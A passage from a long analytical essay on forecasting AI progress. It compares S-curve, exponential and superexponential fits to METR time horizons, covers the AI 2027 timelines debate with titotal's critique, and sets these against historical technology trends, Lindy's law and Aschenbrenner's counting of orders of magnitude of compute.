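Both measures can be justified. A forecaster looking for a bend has reason to give recent models more weight, since any sign of one will show up there. Sandberg and colleagues cite Theodore Modis's suggestion to do this, though Modis also advised trying several weightings and keeping the one that gives the highest ceiling. Logarithms suit measurements whose errors grow in proportion to their size, as those of time horizons roughly do. But they give GPT-2's horizon of a few seconds as much influence as GPT-5's horizon of a few hours.

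Ge and colleagues compared their curves with METR's exponential by the mean squared error in the horizon:

| Curve | What the fit optimised | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Squared error in the horizon | 27.37 |
| Two-part model with S-curves | Likelihood of the results on individual tasks | 203.69 |
| METR's exponential | Squared error in the logarithm of the horizon | 339.93 |
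| Two-part model with splines (flexible curves) | Likelihood of the results on individual tasks | 511.80 |
| Two-part model with exponentials | Likelihood of the results on individual tasks | 2,874.67 |

The single S-curve has less than a tenth of the error of METR's exponential. If the unit is minutes, as the sizes suggest, the S-curve typically misses by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18. Ge and colleagues warn that such comparisons are neither fair nor rigorous. Only the single S-curve was fitted to minimise the error in the table. They also scored every curve on the same AI models they had used to fit it, which favours curves with more parameters. METR's exponential has two parameters, the single S-curve has three, and the two-part model with S-curves has six.

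The errors in the table depend heavily on how each curve was fitted. The two-part model with exponentials can match METR's single exponential almost exactly by setting its second part close to zero, so if both were fitted by the same criterion, it should never do noticeably worse. Yet its error is more than eight times as large. For the same reason, the two-part model with S-curves should do at least about as well as the single S-curve, but its error is more than seven times as large. Differences this large can arise even when the shapes suit the data equally well, so the twelvefold gap between the S-curve and METR's exponential is poor evidence of a plateau.

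### Can one technology after another keep growth exponential?

Ge and colleagues also had a theory of why growth might look exponential and still be about to end. They divide a model's ability into the ability of the underlying language model and the gain from training it to reason step by step before answering, which began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. They multiply the two:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

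Here b is base ability and r is reasoning ability. Both follow S-curves in release date, and the r term is zero for models without reasoning. In this account, larger models and more data drove the early growth until adding more became too expensive, and reasoning drove the growth after that. In the fit, the inflection point is 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning ability.

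These dates are even less reliable than the date from the single curve. The reasoning models in the sample came out over about 14 months, and the estimated inflection point is more than six months after the last of them. Base ability is also hard to observe separately towards the end of the period, because nearly every model in the sample after October 2024 had reasoning training.

A theorem in the paper describes the general case, in which k technologies each follow an S-curve and multiply one another:

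f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, and the inflection points are α apart, with α at least 2. Before its own inflection point, each factor grows roughly like e^x. Afterwards it is close to 1 and contributes almost no further growth. The theorem turns this into three results:

- Up to x = 0, before any technology has reached its inflection point, f grows like e^(kx), to within a factor of five.
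- Between the first and last inflection points, f follows roughly exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²).
- After the last inflection point, f stays between ¼ and 1, where 1 is its ceiling.

With three technologies, for example, growth is roughly e^(3x), then e^(2x), then e^x, and then stops. On a logarithmic chart, the middle phase is a parabola that bends downward.

The proof supports a narrower claim than the story about reasoning. In the theorem, all k technologies contribute to growth from the beginning, so total growth slows each time one runs out. In the story, a new technology arrives and restores the pace. That could continue as long as researchers keep finding new technologies, but the theorem fixes their number in advance. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes this, and that the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning will follow, a question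 they leave to experts in the field.

### What happened next

Ge and colleagues do not give a figure for the plateau, but we can estimate it, because the curve reaches half that height at its inflection point on 6 June 2025. The models released closest to that date, o3 in April and Grok 4 in July, both had horizons between one and a half and two hours, so the curve would level off at roughly three to four hours.

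The preprint is dated 9 February 2026. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, at about 12 hours, and that of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Even half the first figure would be well above the plateau. The two-part model did not do much better. According to the preprint, it stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, and that exponential was far below 12 hours in February.

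The new measurement, for Claude Opus 4.6, exceeded the long-run exponential by about as much as it exceeded the plateau. The central forecast of Kwa and colleagues reaches 167 hours in mid-2029, and counting back at 207 days per doubling gives a horizon of only about two and a half hours in February 2026. The result is evidence against a ceiling of three or four hours and for growth faster than the 2019–2025 average. It does not show that growth has no ceiling, since an S-curve with a much higher ceiling would also fit the new points.

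Scott Alexander made the failure famous in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, where he gave the paper first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", ahead of official forecasts that the growth of solar power was about to level off. He reproduced a chart in which the next model after the analysis, marked with a star, sits far above the fitted curve. He complained that the researchers had placed the bend at the time of their own analysis. Sandberg and colleagues had found the same error in S-curve fits in general five years earlier.

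The criticism is fair when applied to the curve, but less fair to the paper's stated aim. Ge and colleagues wrote that they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to establish a rigorous forecast of their own. They called continued exponential improvement plausible and asked researchers to check, as new data came in, which curves had predicted best. But the paper also makes stronger claims. Its abstract states that the data do not support exponential growth even over shorter periods, and its conclusion describes progress as "plateauing or possibly linear". A fit that depends so heavily on the measure of error can show that a plateau was compatible with the data of late 2025, but not that exponential growth was incompatible with them.

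The preprint's title is a question, with the subtitle "A Competing Hypothesis". The version at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, has a stronger title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract still places the inflection point in the past and keeps the sentence about showing fragility, and it adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate forecasts.

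### The curve that bends upward

Alexander had also written the narrative of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. One of the forecasts behind it gave considerable weight to faster-than-exponential growth.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extends the trend in METR's time horizon at 80% reliability. It starts from 15 minutes, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave exponential growth a 45% chance, superexponential growth 45% and slower-than-exponential growth 10%, while Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

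The doublings then take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.6 months and so on. All of them together, however many there are, fit into

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

so the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. The critic titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, turned the verbal description into an equation, which one can write as

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

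H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ is the first doubling time and α is the 10% reduction. The equation gives meaningless results for dates after the horizon reaches infinity. When titotal used it to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number.

An upward bend is as hard to see early on as a downward one. In the table below, three curves start at 15 minutes with a doubling time of 4.5 months. The logistic curve has an arbitrary ceiling of 10 hours, and the superexponential curve is the one from *AI 2027*, without that model's extra speed-up for AI-assisted research.

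| Time since start | Logistic curve | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 hours | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 2 years | 5.1 hours | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 3 years | 8.7 hours | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |

After a year, the highest curve is less than 40% above the lowest, and an error of a factor of two would hide that gap. The superexponential curve takes about 19 months to reach twice the value of the exponential. After three years, one curve has almost levelled off below 10 hours, while another has reached about five years of full-time work.

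### titotal's objections

The critic, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal, objected mainly that the results came from assumptions rather than data. To represent their uncertainty, Lifland and Jurkovic varied most parameters across many runs of their simulation, but they fixed the starting horizon at 15 minutes and the reduction at 10% in every run. The reduction strongly affects the result because the horizon becomes infinite after T₀/α, which is 45 months with a 10% reduction and 90 months with a 5% reduction.

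The starting horizon does not affect the date when the projected horizon becomes infinite. An AI that could only do tasks that take humans a nanosecond would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could do 15-minute tasks. When a Reddit user ran the full simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

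To show how little the data constrained the choice of curve, titotal fitted two superexponential curves, each with three parameters, to METR's points. They fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Another chart had six curves, each with a plausible story about which points to trust. One assumed that the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 would continue, and another that it was a final burst before a plateau. The dates for a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. Because there were only 11 data points, titotal thought METR had been right to fit nothing more complicated than an exponential.

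The second, more elaborate method in *AI 2027* contains an S-curve with the same weakness. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, to predict when models would reach 1.5, about the level of the best human. They assumed a ceiling near 2.0 rather than estimating it from the scores. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data, the fit implied that scores had already almost stopped rising, which titotal did not believe either. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never reach 1.5. The simulation did not use the fitted curve, because each forecaster entered a range of dates by judgement.

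### What the AI 2027 team conceded

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. In their *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, they agreed that one can draw many lines through the data and reach different conclusions, but they rejected most of the other criticisms.

When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI research in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic thought AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. This exposed one of the mistakes, a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. Fixing it delayed the median date by about nine months. That fix and other corrections, some prompted by a second critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median under Lifland's assumptions from August 2027 to November 2029.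 The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, valued titotal's critique but thought it demanded too close a match with past data in places. The complaint is reasonable for the choice of curve, since a close match to a dozen noisy points is weak evidence about the future. But checking the model against past data also exposed an error that had made the forecast far too early.

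The team did not give up the superexponential curve. They now think they should have given it more than 45%, even though they regard the upward bend in the data so far as weak evidence. They rely on two conceptual arguments:

- An AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If such an AI is possible, and reaching it takes a finite amount of effective compute (physical compute adjusted for better algorithms), the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.
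- Very long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. These skills carry over from one long task to another, so going from 1,000 years to 2,000 years should take less progress than going from one minute to two.

They also answered the point about nanoseconds by arguing that the doubling time depends on the level of ability, not the date. Someone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling time, which moves the curve to the right. This is a good reply to the Reddit experiment, but it doesn't include data that support the 10% reduction.

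The argument from infinite horizons doesn't establish when the curve would bend, and neither does the slogan that every exponential becomes an S-curve. The team concedes that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before AI surpasses people at tasks of every length, though they think this is unlikely. titotal also doubts the argument's premise, and suspects that longer tasks are harder for AI to learn because fewer worked examples of them exist.

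To choose the strength of the bend, Lifland compared the difficulty of projects of different lengths from his own experience as a programmer, before working out what his answers implied for the curve. Comparing hours with weeks, he estimated that each doubling should take about 0.93 times as much progress as the one before. Comparing weeks with years, he got about 0.7. If effective compute grew steadily and the first doubling took 4.5 months, the horizon would become infinite in about 64 months at 0.93 and 15 months at 0.7. Lifland settled on a median of 0.92 for the group's next model, partly because 0.7 fitted the past badly.

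That model, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), moved the median for full automation of coding three to five years later than the original forecast. The team attributed most of the change to better modeling of how AI speeds up research, and wrote that revising the model had changed their views more than new evidence had. The new model also accounts, in more detail than the earlier model did, for slower growth in inputs such as chips, investment and staff, which could bend the trend down. It still includes superexponential growth, but users who doubt the arguments for it can choose an exponential or a slower curve.

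## How long have exponential trends in other technologies lasted?

A short series of measurements can't show where a trend will end, but some trends in older technologies have already ended. The official airspeed record rose from 41 km/h in 1906 to about 3,530 km/h in 1976, doubling roughly every 11 years. The 1976 record, set by the SR-71, an American spy plane, still stands. Had the trend continued, the record would now be about 85,000 km/h, roughly twice the speed needed to escape Earth's gravity.

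*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes three or four generations of aircraft technology, including propellers, turbojets and ramjets, each of which improved until it reached its limits. The essay puts the ramjet's limit at about 3,500 km/h and says nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. Lack of money probably held back speeds more than physics did, since some aircraft had already flown faster. An unmanned ramjet aircraft passed 4,500 km/h in the 1950s, and the rocket-powered X-15 carried a pilot to about 7,270 km/h in 1967. The X-15 doesn't hold the official record because it took off under the wing of a bomber. Satellites and missiles then took over much of the work that might have paid for faster aircraft. Airliners still cruise at about 900 km/h, as they did in 1960.

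Forecasters of the mid-20th century expected much more. In 1961 the American rocket engineer G. Harry Stine extended a curve of the highest speeds at which people had travelled, and it became vertical around 1982. The curve did well at first. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth at about 28,000 km/h that year, and the crew of Apollo 10 reached 39,900 km/h on their way back from the Moon in 1969. No crew has gone much faster since. The speed v that a rocket can gain is

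v = u × ln(M/m)

where u is the speed of its exhaust, M is its mass with fuel and m its mass without. Doubling the speed with the same exhaust squares the ratio M/m. If a rocket starts at 10 times its empty mass, one that goes twice as fast must start at 100 times, and one that goes four times as fast at 10,000 times.

Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes each second, stopped growing exponentially for a different physical reason. It had doubled every 2.7 years, from 740 kHz in Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 to 3.8 GHz in 2004. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop chips ran at about 6 GHz. At the old pace, they would have passed 600 GHz.

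The growth had depended on a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974. The power a transistor uses when it switches is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the clock speed. If engineers shrink a transistor's length and width by a factor s, they can also divide C and V by s and multiply f by s. The transistor's power and area then both fall by a factor of s², so the faster chip gives off no more heat per square millimetre. In the early 2000s engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors that switch at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. With V fixed, shrinking the transistor and raising f as before multiplies the heat per square millimetre by s². Intel cancelled its planned 4 GHz Pentium 4 in 2004, and chipmakers turned to putting several processors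 on one chip.

### Two trends that outlasted their sceptics

Transistor counts kept growing after clock speeds stalled. When Gordon Moore first described the trend in 1965, the count was doubling every year, and he expected similar progress for a decade or longer, as *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) recounts. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors. Fifty years later, in 2021, Apple's M1 Max had 57 billion, an increase of almost 25 doublings.

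Moore himself expected Moore's law to end sooner than it did. According to the physicist Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, in 1995 Moore predicted five more generations of chips, and later three more, with an end around 2015. The trend continued because engineers kept finding ways to make smaller transistors and because customers paid for increasingly expensive factories. *The real cost of sequencing* notes that the industry used Moore's law to plan its research, and that the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years.

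Solar power outgrew official projections for longer. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected 244 gigawatts for 2030. Capacity passed that level in 2016 and reached 2,000 gigawatts in 2024. Successive editions of the agency's *World Energy Outlook* projected that yearly installations would level off, but they kept rising. The IEA says its scenarios show the effects of existing policies and are not forecasts, but many readers used them as forecasts.

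Falling prices drove solar power's growth. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives the price of a watt of solar capacity as $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013. From 1980 the price fell by about 10% a year. Subsidies, notably in Germany, created an early market, and manufacturers cut costs as they produced more. Lower prices then attracted more buyers, and production grew further.

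### How a series of S-curves becomes an exponential

Each method of making something faster or cheaper eventually reaches a limit, but another method may replace it. Suppose that a new technology arrives every D years, and that each follows an S-curve of the same shape with a ceiling c times as high as the last. If x(t) is the total and the series is long enough, then

x(t + D) = c × x(t)

because moving forward by D years replaces every curve with one that is c times as high. With D at ten years and c at 10, the total grows tenfold each decade, with some unevenness between one technology and the next. In the theorem of Ge and colleagues, by contrast, growth slows because the number of technologies is fixed. The exponential lasts only while inventors keep delivering successors that are sufficiently better, and on time. For airspeed, they stopped.

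In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argues that exponential growth will continue for technology as a whole, even though each method, or "paradigm", follows an S-curve. He predicted that Moore's law would end no later than 2019, but he expected three-dimensional chips to become computing's sixth paradigm. The first five were electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He also expected progress to speed up, because he thought more capable methods help people create the next ones. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 machines and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

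Kurzweil derives this acceleration from a short model. Computing power per dollar is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. This gives

dW/dt = k × W

which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computing, N, also grows exponentially, the equation becomes dW/dt = k × N × W, and the growth rate itself grows exponentially. (The formula that Kurzweil writes down as the solution grows more slowly than this, with a growth rate that rises in a straight line.) The model assumes that discoveries never get harder to make. In the terms of Cunningham and colleagues, it sets the strength of the loop at exactly 1.

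Kurzweil also estimated that a human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second and expected supercomputers to match it by 2010. They matched it two or three years late. He expected $1,000 to buy the same power around 2023. A leading graphics card that year cost about $1,600, a little under $1,000 in 2001 money, and was about 240 times too slow in standard arithmetic and about 30 times too slow in the less precise arithmetic that AI models often use. Computing kept getting much cheaper, but more slowly than he had projected.

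### Modis's objections

Modis thinks that a cascade of S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve. The smaller curves last progressively longer until the larger one reaches its midpoint, and then get shorter again. On this account, a labourer who notices that the names on boxes of computers change three times as often as they used to can conclude that the technology is about 87% exhausted. Kurzweil instead takes faster turnover as evidence of acceleration. Faster turnover fits both accounts, so it isn't enough to decide between them.

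Modis also doubts that one technology takes over smoothly from another. In *there will be no singularity extended* (2011), he wrote that periods of slow growth separate the S-curves in a cascade, and he expects them to last about as long as the periods of rapid growth. He also thinks people will stop asking for more computing power, just as they no longer ask for faster cars or thinner pocket calculators. The history of airspeed supports his point about demand.

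Modis's estimate of the ceiling is less convincing. He argues that a logistic curve is clearly distinguishable from an exponential by the time it reaches about 13% of its ceiling, and that a process that has completed less than 10% of its growth can't yet seriously affect society. He concludes that once an exponential trend matters, it can grow only by a further factor of about 7 to 14, though he admits that the moment when a trend begins to matter is subjective. He applied the argument to Moore's law and concluded that transistor counts would grow less than eightfold from their level at the time. But Apple's 2021 chip had 18 times as many transistors as Poulson, the 2012 Intel processor he cited as evidence of a slowdown.

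Modis was also wrong about the internet. He thought the boom was over and that use outside the United States and the European Union would rise from 18% of the population to a ceiling of 33% in ten years. He said use in Africa, China and India would eventually grow by a large factor, but he expected a decade of slow growth first. By 2022, nearly two-thirds of the world's people were online.

The dispute extends to history as a whole. Modis collected 302 milestones from 15 timelines, beginning with the Big Bang, and grouped them into 28 main ones. Kurzweil used these data to argue that change was accelerating. Modis fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to them. The exponential put the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018 and infinite change in the early 2020s, while the S-curve put the next milestone in 2033. His later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, reports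 that none of the milestones predicted by the exponential has appeared. Infinite change hasn't occurred, but whether a milestone has is a matter of opinion, and some people would count the rise of deep learning as one. Modis himself suggests that milestones may only seem to crowd near the present because people remember recent events better.

### Tests on many technologies

Individual cases can support either side, so economists and statisticians have tested extrapolation on large collections of data. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They fitted each formula to the early years of a cost record, forecast the later years and measured the error. In Moore's law, which they generalised to any cost that falls exponentially, cost depends on time:

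cost = A × e^(−at)

In Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost depends on the total number of units Q that manufacturers have ever made:

cost = B × Q^(−w)

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. The two laws usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts, because production usually grew exponentially too. If cumulative production Q grows like e^(gt), Wright's law becomes cost = B × e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with a = wg. If annual production stopped growing, the two forecasts would be very different, because cost would continue to fall exponentially under Moore's law but much more slowly under Wright's.

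Nagy and colleagues found that forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Forecasts became less certain further into the future. The researchers projected that electricity from household solar panels would cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with a range from 0.4 to 11 cents. They dropped one formula, which combined Moore's and Wright's laws, from the comparison because it fitted past data well but produced very poor forecasts.

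Farmer and Lafond worked out how large the errors of such forecasts should be. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock. In a regression on time, a bad year has no effect on later ones. In a random walk its effect is permanent, so the shocks accumulate. A forecaster estimates μ and the typical size of the yearly shocks, K, from a record with m yearly changes. For a forecast τ years ahead, the average squared error, measured in units of K², is

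(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from future shocks, and τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated trend. The fraction in front allows for the error in estimating K.

Six years of data contain five yearly changes, so m = 5 and the fraction is 2. For a forecast three years ahead, the average squared error is 2 × (3 + 9/5) = 9.6 K², so the typical error is its square root, 3.1 K. For six years ahead, the average squared error is 2 × (6 + 36/5) = 26.4 K² and the typical error is 5.1 K. If costs in the record fluctuate by about 15% a year around the trend, as solar prices did, the forecast will typically be off by a factor of 1.6 after three years and 2.2 after six. With fluctuations of 24%, the long-run figure for transistors, the factors are 2.1 and 3.4. With 17 years of data instead of six, the typical error of a six-year forecast falls to 3.1 K, the same as that of a three-year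 forecast from six years of data.

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. Errors grew about as the formula predicts as forecasts reached further ahead, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tended to come in runs. After correcting for this, they estimated that solar modules had about a 5% chance of costing as much in 2030 as in 2013. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or severely enough to make forecasting useless. They also found some evidence that progress was slower than forecast more than 11 years ahead.

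Technologies whose costs fell faster also had larger yearly fluctuations, roughly in proportion. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) cites rates of improvement between 3.1% and 65% a year across technologies. The main AI trends are faster than this range, and they measure inputs or performance rather than cost, so these results are only a rough guide to how far AI forecasts may miss.

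### Which trends get into the record?

These tests probably make extrapolation look better than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record. One was nuclear electricity. Its cost in the United States had roughly doubled or tripled, and for decades official and expert forecasts of that cost were too low by a factor of about three. Dropping such cases makes sense for studying technologies that improve, but a forecaster doesn't know in advance which ones will keep improving.

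Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of cost and production figures for each technology. This excluded any product that improved quickly for four years and then disappeared, and probably nobody collected prices for such products anyway.

If 100 trends begin together and each has a 50% chance of ending in any five-year period, about six will be left after 20 years. People who write about exponential trends will mostly write about those six. They look durable, but each still has a 50% chance of ending within the next five years.

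The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil had chosen points that fitted the curves he wanted. Kurzweil replied in Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT* that the exponential trends become clearer as he adds more points, and asked whether any calculating device from 1901 could offer better value than one from 2001. That is a good defence of his chart of computers, but it doesn't explain why computing, rather than aviation or nuclear power, should represent technology in general.

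The record of sceptics' forecasts is similarly selective. Alexander's "Hall Of Fame" includes only people who predicted a levelling-off too early. People rarely compile correct predictions, such as those of engineers who said in 2003 that clock speeds were about to stall.

### Will a trend last about as long again?

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* falls back on Lindy's law when nobody understands a trend. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott gave an argument for this law in 1993. If the present is equally likely to fall at any point in a trend's life, then the fraction of that life already passed is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A trend that has lasted *a* years will last more than another *s* years if that fraction is below *a*/(*a* + *s*), which has probability *a*/(*a* + *s*).

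For AI's seven-year run, the rule gives a 22% chance (2/9) that the trend ends within two more years and a 50% chance that it lasts at least another seven. The 95% range runs from about nine weeks to 273 years, so the rule excludes very little. Alexander writes that such a trend should continue "on average" for another seven years, but seven years is the median. The mean is infinite because the rule gives too much weight to extremely long durations.

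A different version of the rule does have a mean of seven years. It squares the chance of survival, making it (a/(a + s))², which lowers the median to 2.9 years and raises the chance of ending within two years to 40%. Both versions come from Pareto distributions, which give large weight to rare, very long lifetimes. Alexander assumes a distribution of this kind to get his 22% but says he doesn't know what it would mean for AI.

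We can test the rule on the historical cases by imagining a forecaster in 1975, when all four trends in the table were under way.

| Trend | Began | Age in 1975 | Median end date under the rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed record | 1906 | 69 years | 2044 | Last record set in 1976 |
| Clock speed | 1971 | 4 years | 1979 | Stalled around 2004 |
| Transistors per chip | 1959 | 16 years | 1991 | Still growing in the 2020s |
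| Price of solar modules | 1956 | 19 years | 1994 | Still falling in the 2020s |

Three of the four trends outlasted the median, while the rule would predict two. This is weak evidence about the rule, because there are only four cases and two of them are famous because they lasted. The oldest trend in the table ended first, which shows that age can be a weak guide to how much longer a trend will last.

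The rule assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment and knows only the trend's age. Neither assumption is quite true of AI. People write about a trend when it becomes dramatic or seems to falter, not at random moments. Age is evidence of durability only if some trends are much more durable than others, so that the survivors are mostly the durable ones. In the example of the 100 trends, age carried no information. When a trend is approaching a fixed limit, greater age means less time remains. The essay uses the example of a geyser, which under the rule should erupt again after about as long as it has been quiet. But Old Faithful erupts about every 90 minutes, so a visitor who arrives 80 minutes after the last eruption should expect to wait about ten minutes, not another 80.

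Clock speed shows why knowledge of a trend's cause should override the rule. In 2003 the trend was 32 years old, so the rule implied a 94% chance that it would last two more years. But engineers already knew that heat threatened the trend. In 2001 Intel's Patrick Gelsinger had warned that chips on the same path would produce as much heat per unit area as a nuclear reactor by about 2005.

In *predicting ai* (2024), Vox journalist Kelsey Piper argues that forecasting a trend requires studying its causes. People who expect larger AI models to keep improving accuse sceptics of repeating the IEA's mistake with solar power. The sceptics answer with a joke about a parent who concludes that "my baby will weigh 7.5 trillion pounds". A newborn of just under seven pounds would reach that weight in ten years by doubling every three months. Piper argues that neither comparison settles whether larger models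 will keep improving. Forecasting solar power required studying how manufacturers were cutting costs, and forecasting COVID-19 required estimating how contagious the virus was and whether governments could contain it.

She is right about the baby, since anyone who knows how children grow can immediately reject the extrapolation. Solar power is a harder case for her. Someone who knew nothing about solar panels and just extended the trend line would have made better forecasts than the IEA, whose analysts knew a lot about energy but assumed that policy would stay roughly the same. The engineers who doubted that clock speeds would keep rising knew of a measured limit on voltage and could calculate how soon chips would overheat.

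## What does counting orders of magnitude of compute measure?

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay of his series *Situational Awareness*. He broke AI progress into its causes, estimated how much each had contributed, and added up what he expected them to contribute next. He concluded that it was "strikingly plausible" that AI models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027.

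He counted three sources of progress in orders of magnitude (OOMs):

- Physical compute. The training compute of leading systems had grown by about 0.5 OOMs a year, a factor of roughly 3, for a decade and a half.
- Algorithmic efficiency. Better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given performance by about another 0.5 OOMs a year.
- "Unhobbling", his word for changes that let people use abilities a model already has. Examples are training on human ratings, letting the model reason step by step, and giving it tools such as a web browser.

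The first two multiply to give *effective compute*:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Orders of magnitude (OOMs) are logarithms, so a forecaster can add them. A model trained with 100 times its predecessor's compute (2 OOMs) and algorithms 10 times as efficient (1 OOM) has 3 OOMs more effective compute.

Aschenbrenner used OpenAI's models to relate OOMs to abilities. He likened GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high school student. He estimated that 4.5 to 6 OOMs of effective compute separated GPT-2 from GPT-4. He expected another 3 to 6 in the four years after GPT-4, with a best guess of about 5, and so another jump in ability of the same size. He thought that such a jump from the level of a smart high school student would probably produce models that outperform the best experts in a field.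 He also expected unhobbling to turn chatbots into something like remote workers over the same period.

Aschenbrenner also used the count to argue about timing. Nobody knows how much effective compute artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires, so he thought people should spread their uncertainty over OOMs rather than years. Suppose AGI needs between 0 and 15 more OOMs, with every value equally likely. If developers add 5 OOMs in four years, AGI has a one in three chance of arriving in that time. If they add only 1 OOM in the next four years, the chance for that period is one in 15. He expected such a slowdown after the early 2030s, because companies can't keep multiplying their spending. He therefore thought AGI would most likely come this decade, or else might take a long time.

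### Is the next jump the same size?

Outsiders can count physical compute roughly. Aschenbrenner used Epoch AI's estimates of 4 × 10²¹ operations for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3, and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. He put the whole increase at 3,000 to 10,000 times, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Compute grew almost twice as fast as the long-run pace of 0.5 OOMs a year because OpenAI had moved in one year from a small experiment to a run that filled a data centre. For the four years after GPT-4, he considered 2 more OOMs of compute very likely and 3 plausible. Adding 2 OOMs from algorithms to the lower figure gives only 4, so his best guess of 5 in total depends on the higher one. Epoch AI later estimated that compute grows 5-fold a year, which comes to 2.8 OOMs over four years, close to his higher figure of 3.

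The comparison between the two jumps also depends on how he treated algorithms. If algorithms improve at the same rate in both four-year periods, they add the same number of OOMs to each jump, and the jumps differ only in physical compute. The second jump would then be smaller by 0.5 to 2 OOMs, however fast algorithms improve. A forecaster who raises the estimate of future algorithmic progress can't simply add the extra OOMs to the forecast, because the higher estimate may also enlarge the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

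Aschenbrenner avoided this result by assuming less algorithmic progress in the past (1 to 2 OOMs) than he expected next (2 OOMs). He reasoned that GPT-3 was basically a larger GPT-2, and that OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 in 2022, which left only about two years for better algorithms. Both reasons are sensible, but they imply that the step from preschooler to elementary schooler took about 2 OOMs of effective compute, and the step from there to high schooler took between 2.5 and 4. These three levels are the only points on the scale, and they may be unevenly spaced.

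### How fast do algorithms improve?

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they estimate it from the part of a model's performance that its training compute doesn't explain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) did this for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, using their scores at predicting text. It assumed that better algorithms make a model behave as if it were larger and had seen more data, and that this advantage grows exponentially over time. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), which is roughly a factor of 3 a year. The blog post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with two similar yearly figures, a guess of 4 by Dario Amodei and an estimate of 3 from the falling price of using open models.

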